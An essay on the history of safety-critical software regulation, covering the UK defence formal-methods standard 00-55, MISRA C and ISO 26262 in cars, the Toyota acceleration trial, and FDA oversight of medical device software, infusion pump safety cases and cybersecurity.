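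SHOLIS showed that a supplier could meet the standard, but Praxis was not a typical supplier, because all four of its proof engineers had worked with formal methods for several years. Jones and Thomas think the shortage of people with such knowledge was probably the greatest difficulty in early projects. Praxis found that computer science graduates could learn to read a formal specification in five days, but learning to write a good one took practice on a project with experienced colleagues. IBM used Z on its CICS transaction software and shared a national award with Oxford for the work in 1992. By 2011 little trace of Z remained at IBM's laboratory. Jones and a colleague attribute this mainly to supporters moving on and less sympathetic managers taking over.

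Critics also had good reason to complain about the tools. A Praxis project that ended in 1989 checked its Z specifications with a program that *An International Survey of Industrial Applications of Formal Methods* (Craigen, Gerhart and Ralston, 1993) calls "eccentric", meaning that it got things wrong. The SPARK tools used on SHOLIS were much better, though they still left engineers about 2,200 conditions to deal with.

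The Sizewell B nuclear power station shows how expensive formal verification could be. Westinghouse had written the reactor's protection software without a formal specification, and the British nuclear regulator then decided that the software needed formal verification. The work ran from 1989 to 1993, occupied more than 80 people at its peak and cost £7 million. A review by Nuclear Electric attributed the expense largely to translating the existing specifications by hand. Supporters of formal methods conclude that engineers should write the formal specification first. Amey cites the Lockheed C130J transport aircraft, whose developers used SPARK and spent a quarter of what they had expected because fewer bugs meant less retesting.

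Proof can be hard to sell even if it saves money overall. Galois' *What Works (and Doesn't) Selling Formal Methods* explains that a client must pay for specifications, training and sometimes new tools before seeing any benefit, whereas a few cheap tests will usually find some bugs at once.

The evidence of benefit was also thin when the MoD wrote the standard. Craigen and colleagues reported that the Praxis product from 1989 seemed less troublesome than usual, but could not tell whether this was due to formal methods, object-oriented programming or talented staff. Amey replied that the software industry had adopted other techniques, including object-oriented programming, without any analysis of their merits. The charge of inconsistency is fair, but it is not evidence that proof works. Results from SHOLIS may now understate what proof can do, since the techniques have improved, as Ladkin (2016)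 pointed out in *Data on Proof effectiveness from real projects*.

### Withdrawal and return

Despite industry's opposition, the Ministry of Defence kept the requirement for formal methods when it replaced the interim standard in 1997. The new standard, *Requirements for Safety Related Software in Defence Equipment*, included several examples from SHOLIS, according to Jones and Thomas.

On 29 April 2005 the MoD declared 00-55 obsolete, and it expected 00-56 to cover software as well (Jolliffe, 2014, *Re-Issuing Def Stan 00-55*). By then the ministry was moving from prescribed methods to goals. The 2007 issue of 00-56 required a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by diverse evidence, that a system is safe for a defined purpose and environment (Menon, Hawkins and colleagues, *An Overview of the SoBP for Software*). A supplier could include proofs in the safety case or rely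 on other evidence.

McDermid's *Evolution of the UK Defence Safety Standards* links the proposals for change to industry's experience with the standards and to a wider MoD review. The ministry's long-standing preference for international standards probably mattered too. In 1989 the minister had justified 00-55 on the grounds that no adequate alternative existed, but by 2000 the IEC had ratified IEC 61508. The strength of the evidence does not explain the withdrawal well, because the favourable results from SHOLIS had appeared only five or six years earlier.

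Jolliffe reports that after 00-55 was withdrawn, several attempts to give suppliers usable software guidance under 00-56 failed, while 00-55 remained one of the most frequently downloaded defence standards. The MoD therefore brought it back in 2014 and widened it from software to "programmable elements", which include complex electronics (Parsons, 2014, *Interim Def Stan 00-55 Issue 3*).

The revived standard was much more flexible. Jones and Thomas say it recommended civil standards, including IEC 61508 and the aviation standard DO-178. The preferred route in the Ministry of Defence's *Requirements for Safety of Programmable Elements (PE) in Defence Systems* (2021) is to apply recognised good practice through an established open standard. Contractors may justify an alternative, and they must do more where a civil standard does not meet military needs. A supplier that chooses IEC 61508 therefore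 follows a standard that only recommends the formal methods 00-55 once required.

### The failed mandate in IEC 61508

Supporters of compulsory proof also tried to change IEC 61508. Jones and Thomas say that major European companies "repeatedly frustrated attempts" to make formal methods mandatory for software at SIL 4, the most demanding safety integrity level. They do not name the companies or say why the companies objected. Both consider formal methods essential to high-quality software, and Thomas co-founded Praxis. Since companies have no vote in the IEC, any that opposed the change would have had to work through national bodies and the experts on the committee.

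*The Use of Formal Methods*, a chapter on improving IEC 61508, supports formal methods but makes a respectable technical argument against requiring them without specifying what must be proved. The term covers a whole class of techniques, so a company could ask a summer intern to prove that a design met its requirements and then claim to have used formal methods, even if the intern had misunderstood the requirements or the engineers had later changed the design. The chapter proposes requiring developers to demonstrate rigorously that the design meets the requirements, that the source code meets the design and that the machine code matches the source code. It also lists 26 tasks, from specification to test generation, for which it considers formal methods mature enough for industrial use.

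Firms may also fear setting a precedent. Thomas attended a meeting at NATS, the British air traffic control company, before it ordered a new system called iFACTS. Somebody objected that if NATS gave its regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority, formal proofs as evidence of safety, the regulator might demand equally strong evidence from then on. A firm that had already produced a proof would struggle to argue that proof was impracticable. NATS bought the system anyway, and the developers used Z and SPARK. This is one participant's recollection, so it doesn't show how common the fear was.

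AI systems can now write proofs, which reopens the argument about cost and scarce specialists. *please measure verification burden*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests measuring the burden of verification in tokens, the units of text that a language model processes, or in money spent running the model. It dismisses the cost figures from human projects as mostly anecdotal.

Proof took only 6.5% of the effort on SHOLIS, so automating all of it would have saved little directly. Unit tests took 25%, and Amey thinks the project is good evidence for abandoning comprehensive unit testing where developers use languages such as SPARK. Replacing tests with proof would therefore save more effort. But the faults that system tests found often originated in the requirements or in their translation into Z, and an automatic proof against a mistaken specification would leave such faults in place. Human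 provers caught some of them because they had to read the specification closely, so a project that hands the proofs to AI would need another way to ensure that someone reads it closely.

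## 1990 to 2018: car software, MISRA and ISO 26262

Britain's Ministry of Defence could demand mathematical proof because it was the customer for the software. Carmakers are the customers for most car software, which they buy from suppliers as part of a braking or engine system. No government obliged carmakers to follow a software safety standard, but they helped write one, ISO 26262, and put it into their suppliers' contracts.

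### MISRA's guidelines

According to *The MISRA C Coding Standard* (Bagnara, Bagnara and Hill, 2018), the Motor Industry Software Reliability Association (MISRA) began in 1990 as a project in SafeIT, a British government research programme. Ford, Jaguar, Rover, Lotus and several component makers controlled the consortium. In November 1994 it published *Development Guidelines for Vehicle Based Software*, which gave advice on topics from hazard analysis to subcontracting. MISRA describes the guidelines as the car industry's first approach to functional safety.

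Bob Malcolm, who coordinated the research programme, wrote in a foreword that adoption would be voluntary. He thought this had encouraged the consortium to offer real benefits "rather than burdensome restrictions". The firms writing the guidelines would also have to pay for following them, so they had little reason to include anything they could not afford.

In 2000 ISO republished the 1994 guidelines as a technical report, ISO/TR 15497, *Road vehicles — Development guidelines for vehicle based software*. The report updated some references but left the recommendations unchanged. Because technical reports contain no requirements, the guidelines gained international recognition without becoming binding.

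Buyers could still give the MISRA guidelines commercial force. *Automotive Software Engineering Using the MISRA Guidelines* (Ward and Kendall, 2000) describes how a British carmaker used them when buying an electronic system from an American supplier.

### MISRA C and the error behind one rule

The 1994 guidelines advised firms to consider using only a restricted part of a programming language. Ford and Land Rover were each writing their own rules for C, the language most used in embedded systems, when MISRA's members decided that a common set would be more useful. MISRA published the first version of these common rules, called MISRA C, in 1998.

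C needs such rules because the language leaves the result of some operations undefined, which lets compilers produce fast code for almost any processor. Suppose a brake controller stores its fault records in a number with 32 binary digits, one for each fault from 0 to 31. To record fault 3, the program shifts the number 1 three places to the left, which gives 1000 in binary. An engineer who later adds fault 32 might expect a shift of 32 places to push the 1 off the end and leave zero, in which case a test would show that the fault had not been recorded.

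But Intel processors since the 286 use only the last five binary digits of the shift count. In binary, 32 is 100000, and its last five digits are all zero, so if the compiler translates the instruction directly, the processor does not shift the number at all. The controller then records fault 0, which has not happened, and a mechanic replaces the wrong part.

Rule 12.2 in the 2012 edition of MISRA C prevents this by requiring the shift count to stay in range, here from 0 to 31. Software tools can check much of the code automatically, but they cannot settle every case because a shift count may depend on values known only when the program runs.

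MISRA C lets firms break some of its rules if they explain why. Mandatory guidelines allow no exceptions, required guidelines allow exceptions that are formally recorded, and the rest are advisory. Rule 11.4, for example, advises against converting whole numbers into memory addresses, but software that operates hardware sometimes has to do this. As Bagnara and colleagues explain, a programmer should be able to convince a colleague quickly that the exception is both necessary and safe. Since 2016, firms may also set aside advisory guidelines they consider worthless for particular code, if they record the reason. This flexibility makes the rules practical for firms with a lot of old or bought-in software, but it also makes the value of a compliance claim depend on the quality of the recorded exceptions.

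By 2004 MISRA had received so many comments from other industries that it addressed the second edition to anyone writing critical software in C. Van Eikema Hommes (2016) reports in *Assessment of Safety Standards for Automotive Electronic Control Systems*, a study for the American road-safety regulator, that ISO 26262 later recommended the rules too. A contract that requires ISO 26262 therefore includes MISRA C as a recommendation. The rules cover only coding, but Van Eikema Hommes notes that most software-related accidents result from flawed requirements. HSE had found the same pattern in the 34 industrial incidents it studied.

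### Why German firms wanted their own standard

IEC 61508 became a German standard in 2001. Ross (2016) recalls in *Functional Safety for Road Vehicles* that letters between the German car industry's association and the association of TÜV inspection bodies then led carmakers and suppliers to form an expert group. Ross had sold safety control systems for industrial plant before he joined the supplier Continental Teves and the expert group in 2004.

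IEC 61508 was a poor fit for cars. It assumes that a separate safety system watches over a machine, so that an accident requires both to fail. In a car, a function the driver wants, such as steering, may itself have to be safe. The law probably also gave the industry a reason to write a more specific standard. German courts judge manufacturers against the state of the art, and once IEC 61508 was a national norm, an injured driver's lawyer could have used it as the benchmark. The new standard gave the industry a benchmark it had helped to set.

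The Germans worked closely with French firms, and Germany and France sent the largest delegations when an ISO working group first met in Berlin in 2005. According to Ross, everybody wanted a "lean standard". The first edition of ISO 26262, published in November 2011, had ten parts and about 1,000 requirements. It applied only to mass-produced passenger cars of up to 3.5 tonnes. The 2018 edition extended the standard to lorries, buses and motorcycles.

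ISO 26262 kept IEC 61508's idea of grading safety work by risk but changed how engineers choose the grade. They place each hazard in classes for severity, exposure and controllability instead of calculating an acceptable probability of failure. Controllability is how easily the driver or somebody nearby could prevent the harm, and it has no counterpart in the calculation for a chemical reactor.

### Rating one hazard

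The result is an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A, the least demanding, to D. Ross quotes the standard's description of risk as a function of severity (S), controllability (C) and the frequency of the hazardous event (f):

R = F(f, C, S), where f = E × λ

E is exposure, or how often the car is in a situation where the failure would be dangerous, and λ is the failure rate. Engineers leave λ out when they choose the level, because the level determines how much work they must do to keep failures rare.

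Severity runs from S1 to S3, exposure from E1 to E4 and controllability from C1 to C3, and higher numbers are worse. Engineers look up the combination in a table, which is equivalent to adding the three numbers. A total of 7 means ASIL A, 8 means B, 9 means C and 10 means D. Anything lower is "QM", for which ordinary quality management is enough. Each scale also has a zero class for negligible cases, which need no ASIL.

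Van Eikema Hommes gives the example of adaptive cruise control, which uses radar to keep a safe distance from the car ahead. A driver leaves it on while taking a tightly curved motorway exit. The radar cannot follow the bend, the car does not slow down enough, and it hits the vehicle in front. The possible injuries put the hazard in S3. Drivers spend little time on exit ramps, so exposure is E2. The standard's examples treat the loss of a driver-assistance system as C0 or C1, because drivers can brake for themselves. With C1, the total is 3 + 2 + 1 = 6, so this potentially fatal hazard is rated QM.

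The rating depends heavily on the two estimates that are hardest to make:

| Controllability | Rating in a rare situation (S3, E2) | Rating in a common situation (S3, E4) |
|---|---|---|
| C1: easy to control | QM | ASIL B |
| C2: usually controllable | ASIL A | ASIL C |
| C3: hard to control | ASIL B | ASIL D |

A driver who trusts the cruise control may react late, and in many cases pilots have misunderstood what their automation was doing. Testing drivers' reactions would help, but engineers choose the ASIL early, usually before the controls and warnings exist. Van Eikema Hommes suggests basing the ASIL on severity alone when there are no valid statistics, as the aviation standard DO-178C does for software. Some in the industry object that this would raise costs.

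A hazard takes its final rating from the worst driving situation, so another scenario could raise the hazard in the example above QM. The radar in the example also has a limitation rather than a fault, and ISO 26262 covers only hazards caused by malfunctions. Carmakers later needed a separate standard, ISO 21448, for systems that work as designed but don't perform well enough to be safe.

Ekkehard Helmig, a German lawyer who advises car suppliers, describes a more worrying case in a paper for the conference organiser IQPC. An engine loses power at high speed, and the driver has to cross from the fast lane to the hard shoulder between closely spaced lorries. Helmig says this defect received ASIL A and thinks it deserved D. He names no manufacturer, so readers cannot check the reasoning behind the rating. But A and D are three points apart, a large disagreement on scales with only three or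 four classes each.

### What the committee dropped or left vague

Much of what the experts discussed between 2005 and 2011 never reached the final text of ISO 26262. Ross reports that some material survived only as footnotes, some disappeared, and the wording was a compromise between the experts. The standard lists activities that firms must carry out but rarely explains how to do them well. This was reasonable, because a recommended design stops being good advice once somebody finds a better one.

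One deleted passage, from a draft of the guidance in Part 10, said that reviewers, auditors and assessors could face additional independence criteria, to keep their evaluations objective. Helmig, who notes the deletion, calls the passage "crucial". Its removal changed less than that suggests, because the passage said only what checks "can" include, and Part 2 of the standard still requires more independence at higher ASILs.

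The remaining requirement is vague, though. Two speakers at a 2012 conference complained that it did not prevent economic bias or stop a company from hiring a reviewer likely to agree with it. Helmig proposed deleting the independence requirement for safety managers at the next revision and relying on the industry's quality-management standard instead, because Helmig feared that managers would become personally liable for decisions they could not fully control.

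The central term is also loosely defined. ISO 26262 defines safety as the absence of "unreasonable risk", meaning risk judged unacceptable in a certain context according to society's moral concepts. IEC 61508 had also left tolerable risk open to interpretation.

### How the standard spread without a law

Liability gave manufacturers a strong reason to adopt ISO 26262. In a June 2009 case about airbags, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that a manufacturer must take every safety measure that is feasible and reasonable under the state of the art in science and engineering when the product goes on sale. Helmig reads the ruling as meaning that a firm can no longer excuse itself by showing that it followed industry custom. For functional safety, lawyers and engineers soon treated ISO 26262 as that state of the art. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles*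 (2018) says the standard contains the current state of technology "more or less completely".

Under German tort law, an injured person must show that a defect caused the injury, and the manufacturer must then show that it met its duties of care (Chambers, *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, 2025). A manufacturer that followed ISO 26262 has years of hazard analyses and reviews to show the court, while one that ignored it has to explain why its own method was as good.

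Following ISO 26262 does not guarantee a successful defence, because the court's test includes scientific knowledge, such as research on how drivers behave, which the standard does not oblige firms to apply. In the United States, only some states allow a defence based on the state of technology, although evidence that a firm matched or exceeded the industry's best practice helps its case everywhere. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt a new product liability directive, and Legal 500, a legal directory, expects Germany's version to make successful claims much more likely.

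ISO 26262 spread through contracts to suppliers that injured drivers might never sue. Suppliers do most of the design work on vehicle electronics and keep their designs confidential, even from the carmakers that buy them. The National Academies' *Safety Assurance Processes for Automotive Electronics*, a 2012 report for the American regulator, found that carmakers therefore often look at how a supplier developed its software and whether it followed a recognised process. ISO 26262 gave carmakers and suppliers a common list of things to check.

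Carmakers wrote ISO 26262 into development contracts even before it took effect, according to Helmig. The standard also requires customers and suppliers to agree in writing who will do which safety work, so the obligations pass down the supply chain. Eustacchio (2026), in *Product Liability and Safety 2026*, reports from Austria that development contracts increasingly set out responsibilities for hazard analysis and safety validation in line with the standard.

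International trade spread the standard beyond Europe, because a supplier that wanted European customers had to be ready for it whatever its own government required. The Japan Automobile Research Institute (JARI) set up an advisory committee in March 2011, eight months before the standard's publication, and more than 20 companies joined its research programme. JARI's *Functional Safety (ISO26262)* describes working groups to interpret the text, a practical guide and a partnership with MIRA, the British consultancy that had managed the MISRA project. Translations into Japanese, Korean and Chinese followed.

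Existing law helped the adoption of ISO 26262 in Europe, although no law mentioned the standard. To get a new model approved, carmakers already had to show European authorities that they had carried out certain safety analyses. American carmakers certify their own vehicles, so they did not need this approval.

### Toyota's throttle software

In 2009 Toyota began to recall millions of vehicles over unintended acceleration. The German expert group had already been at work for at least five years, so the recalls cannot be why the industry wrote ISO 26262. But they tested whether a scandal would lead the United States to make the standard compulsory.

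The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American regulator, asked NASA engineers to examine Toyota's electronic throttle. They analysed how it could fail and inspected the software. The government report, in February 2011, found no electronic cause, and lawyers suing Toyota called it flawed, according to headlines listed in ABA Journal's *Judge OKs $1.6B pact in Toyota class action*. NASA cautioned that failing to find a fault did not prove that none existed.

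In October 2013, an Oklahoma jury considered whether Toyota's electronics had caused a fatal crash. Jean Bookout's 2005 Camry had sped down an exit ramp in 2007 and hit an embankment, injuring her and killing her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. According to Safety Research & Strategies' *Toyota Electronics = Guilty In Bookout*, this was the first unintended-acceleration trial in which the plaintiffs centred their case on Toyota's electronics. Toyota denied any defect and blamed driver error.

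Michael Barr, a software engineer who testified for the plaintiffs, said that the throttle code broke MISRA C's rules about 80,000 times. The plaintiffs' law firm, Beasley Allen, also says the software "did not conform to industry standards". Both claims come from the plaintiffs' side. MISRA C was voluntary, and as Bagnara and colleagues point out, breaking one of its rules is not necessarily a software error. A very large number of violations is good evidence that Toyota did not follow MISRA C, but much weaker evidence that a particular violation made the car accelerate.

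The jury found for Bookout on product liability and decided that Toyota had acted in "reckless disregard" of Bookout's rights, according to the District Court of Oklahoma County's *Verdict Form* for Bookout's claims. It rejected a claim of deceit and did not find that Toyota had acted intentionally and with malice. The form had no question about software, MISRA C or the cause of the acceleration. The jurors probably accepted that something was wrong with the electronics, given how the plaintiffs argued the case, but the verdict does not show whether the coding rules influenced them.

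The jury awarded $1.5 million to Bookout and the same to Schwarz's family, according to KGOU's *Punitive Settlement Reached In Oklahoma Toyota Case* (2013). Toyota settled confidentially the next day, before the jury could set punitive damages, so no appeals court ruled on how much weight courts should give to a voluntary coding standard. A California jury had sided with Toyota in another unintended-acceleration trial earlier that month, according to *Jury Finds 'Reckless Disregard' in Toyota Unintended-Acceleration Death*. Still, other manufacturers could see from the Oklahoma case that a plaintiff's expert might compare their code with MISRA C line by line, even if they had never promised to follow it.

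The regulator, NHTSA, responded more mildly. The National Academies had reported in 2012 that NHTSA did not prescribe how carmakers should design or test their electronics, and had advised it to learn more about the industry's standard-setting and take part in it. NHTSA set up a research programme to strengthen voluntary standards and study whether minimum requirements were feasible, but it did not make ISO 26262 compulsory.

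American law made that step difficult. Congress requires federal vehicle safety standards to be "stated in objective terms", and NHTSA usually meets this requirement with a physical test that a vehicle passes or fails. Van Eikema Hommes notes that process standards such as ISO 26262 offer no comparable measurement. An inspector can measure a car's stopping distance, but classifying a hazard as C1 or C2 takes judgment. NHTSA would have had to convert such judgments into tests before it could make ISO 26262 a federal vehicle standard. Britain's HSE could use IEC 61508 as a benchmark because its inspectors enforce a general duty to reduce risk.

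## 1997 to 2023: software in medical devices

American carmakers certify their own vehicles, but medical device makers generally need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a device in the United States, unless it poses little risk. Between 1997 and 2023 the FDA used this power to promote a software standard, safety cases for infusion pumps and guidance on cybersecurity, with very different results.

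### The Therac-25 overdoses

The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation-therapy machine, gave at least six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, and some of them died (Leveson and Turner, *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, 1993). The software error that caused two of the overdoses, in Tyler, Texas, also existed in an older model, the Therac-20, but that machine had hardware interlocks that limited the consequences. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had left equivalent interlocks out of the Therac-25 and relied on software.

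The FDA declared the Therac-25 defective in May 1986, eleven months after the first overdose. It could recommend a recall but not force one, and AECL was still revising its corrections when the sixth overdose happened. In February 1987 the company announced a hardware circuit that would stop the beam after one pulse of excessive radiation, whatever the software did. Leveson and Turner call the FDA's response impressive once it became involved, given how little experience it had with such problems, but they credit hospital users with finding the faults and forcing AECL to act.

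In 1987 J. A. Rawlinson of the Ontario Cancer Institute suggested that an independent panel analyse the safety of each new type of accelerator before hospitals used it. The FDA extended its guidelines to cover software, but an international standard for medical software took almost two more decades.

### IEC 62304 and the 1997 law

The Food and Drug Administration Modernization Act of 1997 gave firms a practical reason to follow consensus standards. It lets the FDA recognise all or part of a standard. A firm may then declare that its device conforms instead of submitting all the underlying evidence. A firm may use another method if it supplies evidence that the method is adequate. The FDA can ask for the data behind a declaration, and falsifying a declaration is illegal.

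The FDA regularly revises its list of recognised standards, and its *Modifications to the List of Recognized Standards, Recognition List Number* (2016) announced the 43rd set of changes. The list includes IEC 62304, which covers how firms plan, write, test and maintain medical software. The FDA's *Content of Premarket Submissions for Device Software Functions* (2023) encourages firms to consider the standard, and firms can submit a declaration of conformity in place of some of the documents the FDA would otherwise want to see.

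IEC 62304 is based on SW68, an American standard that the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI) published in 2001. A joint IEC and ISO group adapted SW68, added safety classes and published the result in 2006. According to AAMI's *Medical device software* (2016), the American experts on the international committee came from AAMI's software group. Most of that group's members worked for manufacturers or consultancies, including Medtronic, Baxter and Johnson & Johnson, and a few worked for hospitals. One of its two co-chairs, John Murray, worked for the FDA. AAMI notes that an official's participation does not amount to government endorsement, but Murray's participation gave the FDA an early chance to object to anything it could not accept.

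The safety classes determine how much work a firm must do. The IEC's *Medical device software* (2015), an amendment to the standard, defines them by the harm that remains possible after protections outside the software have done their job:

| Class | What the software could contribute to | Examples of the work required |
|---|---|---|
| A | No hazardous situation, or only an acceptable risk | Requirements and system tests |
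| B | An unacceptable risk of an injury that is not serious | As for A, plus a documented architecture |
| C | An unacceptable risk of death or serious injury | As for B, plus a detailed design for every unit |

To classify software, engineers assume that it will fail. They may then count hardware, independent software or healthcare procedures as outside protection. Under this scheme, the interlocks on a Therac-20 might have justified a lower class for its software. The same code in a Therac-25 would have belonged in class C, because nothing outside the software protected the patient from an error.

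*What to expect in the next revision of IEC 62304*, by Furlong and Christian Kaestner, who has helped write the standard since 2013, describes the 2015 changes to the classes as "softening". The changes were meant to help manufacturers whose software kept ending up in class C. They are reasonable when a mechanical stop actually limits the dose, but riskier when the protection is a procedure that a tired nurse has to remember.

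The same amendment added a clause for legacy software, meaning older products still on sale without enough evidence that their developers followed the current standard. The clause lets firms review past incidents and the risks of continued use instead of applying the full development process. The IEC wanted to help manufacturers who "must show compliance to the standard to meet European Directives", which suggests that the nominally voluntary standard had largely become a condition of doing business in Europe. But Kaestner says in Jama Software's *IEC 62304 Edition 2* that firms have "to some extent" used the clause "to cheat".

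Some firms also keep their paperwork separate from their engineering, a practice sociologists call decoupling. The Johner Institute, a German consultancy on medical device regulation, reports that the chapter on software requirements in IEC 62304 is so confusing that even some large corporations write two versions of the requirements document, "one for the auditors and one for the developers". The institute blames the standard's muddled categories rather than dishonest firms, and still calls IEC 62304 its favourite standard.

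### The second edition

The standard has never had a second edition, although committees have been working on one for most of the past decade:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2018 | A draft goes to a vote and fails |
| October to December 2019 | A revised draft passes in the IEC but fails in ISO and in CENELEC, the European electrotechnical standards body |
| January to March 2021 | Members vote on a third version |
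| August 2021 | The 2006 edition is reconfirmed |
| Around the end of 2021 | The project is withdrawn |
| 2025 | A new team circulates a fresh draft and receives about 1,500 comments |
| July 2026 | The team plans a second committee draft |

The results of the first two votes come from notes that committee officers attached to the drafts, including the IEC's *Health software* (2021). Kaestner attributes the failure to disagreement among important stakeholders. By contrast, all 30 ISO members that voted on the 2015 amendment, which made compliance easier, supported it. That fits the theory that established firms resist expensive changes, but the comparison is imperfect because the amendment went to ISO's committee on quality management for medical devices, while the failed drafts went to its health informatics committee and would also have extended the standard to software such as fitness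 apps.

The current team has about 70 experts, of whom 20 to 25 are active. Kaestner estimates that if three people discussed each of the 1,500 comments for five minutes, it would take 47 working person-days. The team plans to replace the three classes with two levels by combining B and C. The plan would also require architectural planning at both levels and move the legacy clause into a non-binding annex, so the new edition could be stricter than the old one in some respects.

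The Johner Institute thinks publication of the second edition of IEC 62304 may slip to 2029. IntuitionLabs' *IEC 62304 Edition 2* (2026) reports that the July draft put its guidance on AI in an annex that adds no mandatory requirements. Until the committee finishes, manufacturers will keep working to the 2006 text and its one amendment.

### Safety cases for infusion pumps

An infusion pump delivers a drug or other fluid to a patient at a set rate. From 2005 to 2009, the FDA received about 56,000 reports of adverse events associated with these pumps, according to Pharma IQ's *Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative*. Disabled World, citing FDA data, says the events included more than 500 deaths. A report does not establish that the pump caused the harm, but manufacturers also issued 87 recalls in those five years. The FDA placed 14 of them in Class I, its most serious category, and 70 in Class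 II.

The problems affected many manufacturers and types of pump, and the FDA traced many of them to design and engineering. Its *Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative* concluded that responding to failures case by case "has not been adequate". In April 2010 the agency therefore issued draft guidance recommending a safety case for new and modified pumps. It beta-tested the method before publishing the final version in December 2014.

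The FDA borrowed the method from British defence and academic research, and the evidence for this is unusually clear because the FDA named its sources. Its final guidance refers readers to the Ministry of Defence's 2007 issue of 00-56 and to Tim Kelly's 1998 doctoral thesis at the University of York on how to build and manage safety cases. It also lists a 2009 report on medical devices by Charles Weinstock and John Goodenough of Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. The FDA's definition of a safety case closely resembles the British one.

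A safety case has three elements. A claim states something about the system, evidence supports it, and an argument explains why the evidence is good enough. Suppose a hospital pump delivers a strong painkiller that becomes dangerous above 10 millilitres an hour. The top claim is that the pump will not give a harmful overdose. Part of the case beneath it might look like this:

| Possible cause | Claim | Argument | Evidence |
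|---|---|---|---|
| One key press registers twice, so 5 becomes 55 | The pump will not start at the wrong rate | The software ignores an immediate repeat of the same key and rejects any rate above 10 for this drug | Results of repeated key presses and attempts to enter excessive rates |
| A broken valve lets gravity drain the bag | The flow stops before the patient receives a harmful dose | A separate clamp closes the tube when a sensor detects excessive flow | Tests with broken valves and the bag at different heights |
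| The engineers overlooked a cause | The list of causes is sufficiently complete | The engineers compared it with failures of similar pumps | Records of searches through complaints, recalls and published studies |

The first two causes appear in the FDA's lists of examples, which span eight tables and include children or pets tampering with a pump at home. The last row is part of what the FDA calls a confidence case, an argument that the hazard analysis is complete. In the final guidance, the FDA recommends making this case and checking that every hazardous situation has at least one tested control. It also asks firms to justify their criteria for deciding that a control is good enough, and to keep the case up to date throughout the pump's life.

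The FDA (2014) described the 2010 text of its guidance as a "special control" draft. Special controls are requirements that the FDA can attach to medium-risk devices, but the final version contains only "nonbinding recommendations" and allows other approaches that satisfy the law. A firm still had to persuade the FDA that its pump was as safe and effective as one already on the market, and the agency said it expected most changes to a pump to require a new application. The FDA also expected a firm that modified an old pump without a safety case to write one. The guidance therefore applied to older designs that the legacy clause in IEC 62304 would have treated more leniently.

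### Why safety cases did not spread

The FDA wrote the guidance for one group of medium-risk devices with a bad record and did not extend the recommendation to medical devices generally, probably partly because of cost. Every newly developed pump needs its own safety case, although firms may reuse the general structure of an earlier one. A software process that follows IEC 62304 can support many products, and firms can use the same records in several countries.

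Reviewing an argument also takes skills that checking a declaration does not. The guidance named one official, Richard Chapman, as the contact for questions about safety cases. Chapman also presented the approach to a group of software certification specialists in *The Role of Evidence in the Review of Infusion Pumps* (2015). This suggests that a small part of the FDA was responsible for the expertise, though it doesn't show how many reviewers could assess a safety case.

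The FDA already had a simpler system for other devices, in which it asks for more software documentation for riskier devices. Its 2023 guidance aligns terms and recommendations with standards such as IEC 62304 where possible. The agency later added a note to the pump guidance saying that pumps should generally meet the more demanding of the two documentation levels. Pump makers therefore have to deal with both safety cases and documentation levels, which gives makers of other devices little reason to ask for safety cases too.

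### The dispute over confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, who had investigated the Therac-25 with Clark Turner, became a prominent critic of safety cases. She argues that they invite confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Engineers who have to argue that a pump is safe will naturally collect reasons to think so, and Leveson would have them look for ways it could be dangerous instead.

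This could happen with the painkiller pump. The engineers prove that the software rejects any rate above 10 millilitres an hour, and the case looks strong. But if a nurse loads a bag with ten times the usual concentration and doesn't update the pump's concentration setting, a permitted rate of 5 millilitres an hour delivers ten times the intended dose. All the evidence in the table is still true despite the overdose. The FDA lists an incorrect concentration among its examples, so a careful team should find this cause, but a team that stopped once its argument looked convincing might miss it.

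In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because they assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway after decades of service.

Defenders reply that bias can affect any method. They argue that engineers can be just as complacent when filling in a hazard table or declaring conformity with a standard, and that a sceptical reader can at least see which claims to challenge in a written argument. They also recommend stating possible objections in the case and answering them. The FDA's guidance partly meets this recommendation by asking for the confidence case, and the agency's reviewers compare firms' arguments with reports of what happened to pumps already in use.

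The reply is persuasive only if a sceptical reader actually reads the safety case. If nobody outside the project examines it, it probably deserves Leveson's criticism. An FDA reviewer has no stake in selling the pump and can draw on failures at rival companies, which is an advantage over an internal review. But the reviewer mostly sees evidence that the manufacturer selected, so the firm still has to reward someone on its staff for finding problems. Recall figures would not settle the dispute, because closer scrutiny can increase the number of recalls even as pumps become safer.

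### From cybersecurity advice to section 524B

In October 2014, two months before the final pump guidance, the FDA issued guidance on the security evidence firms should include in their applications. It recommended that firms identify threats and vulnerabilities, assess the possible effect on patients and document their protections. The FDA could ask about security as part of its review of safety and effectiveness, but no statute specified what a firm had to provide.

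The agency evidently did not think this was enough. It issued fuller drafts in 2018 and 2022, and it asked Congress for explicit powers. Congress granted them in a spending bill that President Biden signed on 29 December 2022, which added section 524B to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act.

Section 524B covers devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. An applicant must submit a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after sale, including a procedure for handling reports from outsiders. It must maintain processes that give reasonable assurance of security, and it must make updates available. It must also supply a software bill of materials, which lists the commercial, open-source and other ready-made components in the product. If someone finds a flaw in a widely used component, the manufacturer and its customers can quickly check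 the list to see whether they are affected.

The duties applied to applications submitted from 29 March 2023. The FDA said that before 1 October 2023 it would generally not refuse to accept applications solely because they lacked security information, and would work with firms in the meantime. From 1 October, nine years after the first advice, it could return an incomplete application before assessing the device, so a manufacturer that left out the security plan risked losing months of sales.

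Congress required practices similar to those in the FDA's guidance, but in its own words rather than by incorporating the guidance by reference. The FDA then published new guidance in September 2023 on how to meet the requirements. The agency had already asked for a "cybersecurity bill of materials" in its 2018 draft, so its advice is a plausible source for that requirement in the law, though other organisations were promoting such lists at the time. Recognised standards help with the details, and In Compliance's *FDA Updates Its Recognized Standards List* reports that the FDA has added SW96, an AAMI standard on managing security risks.

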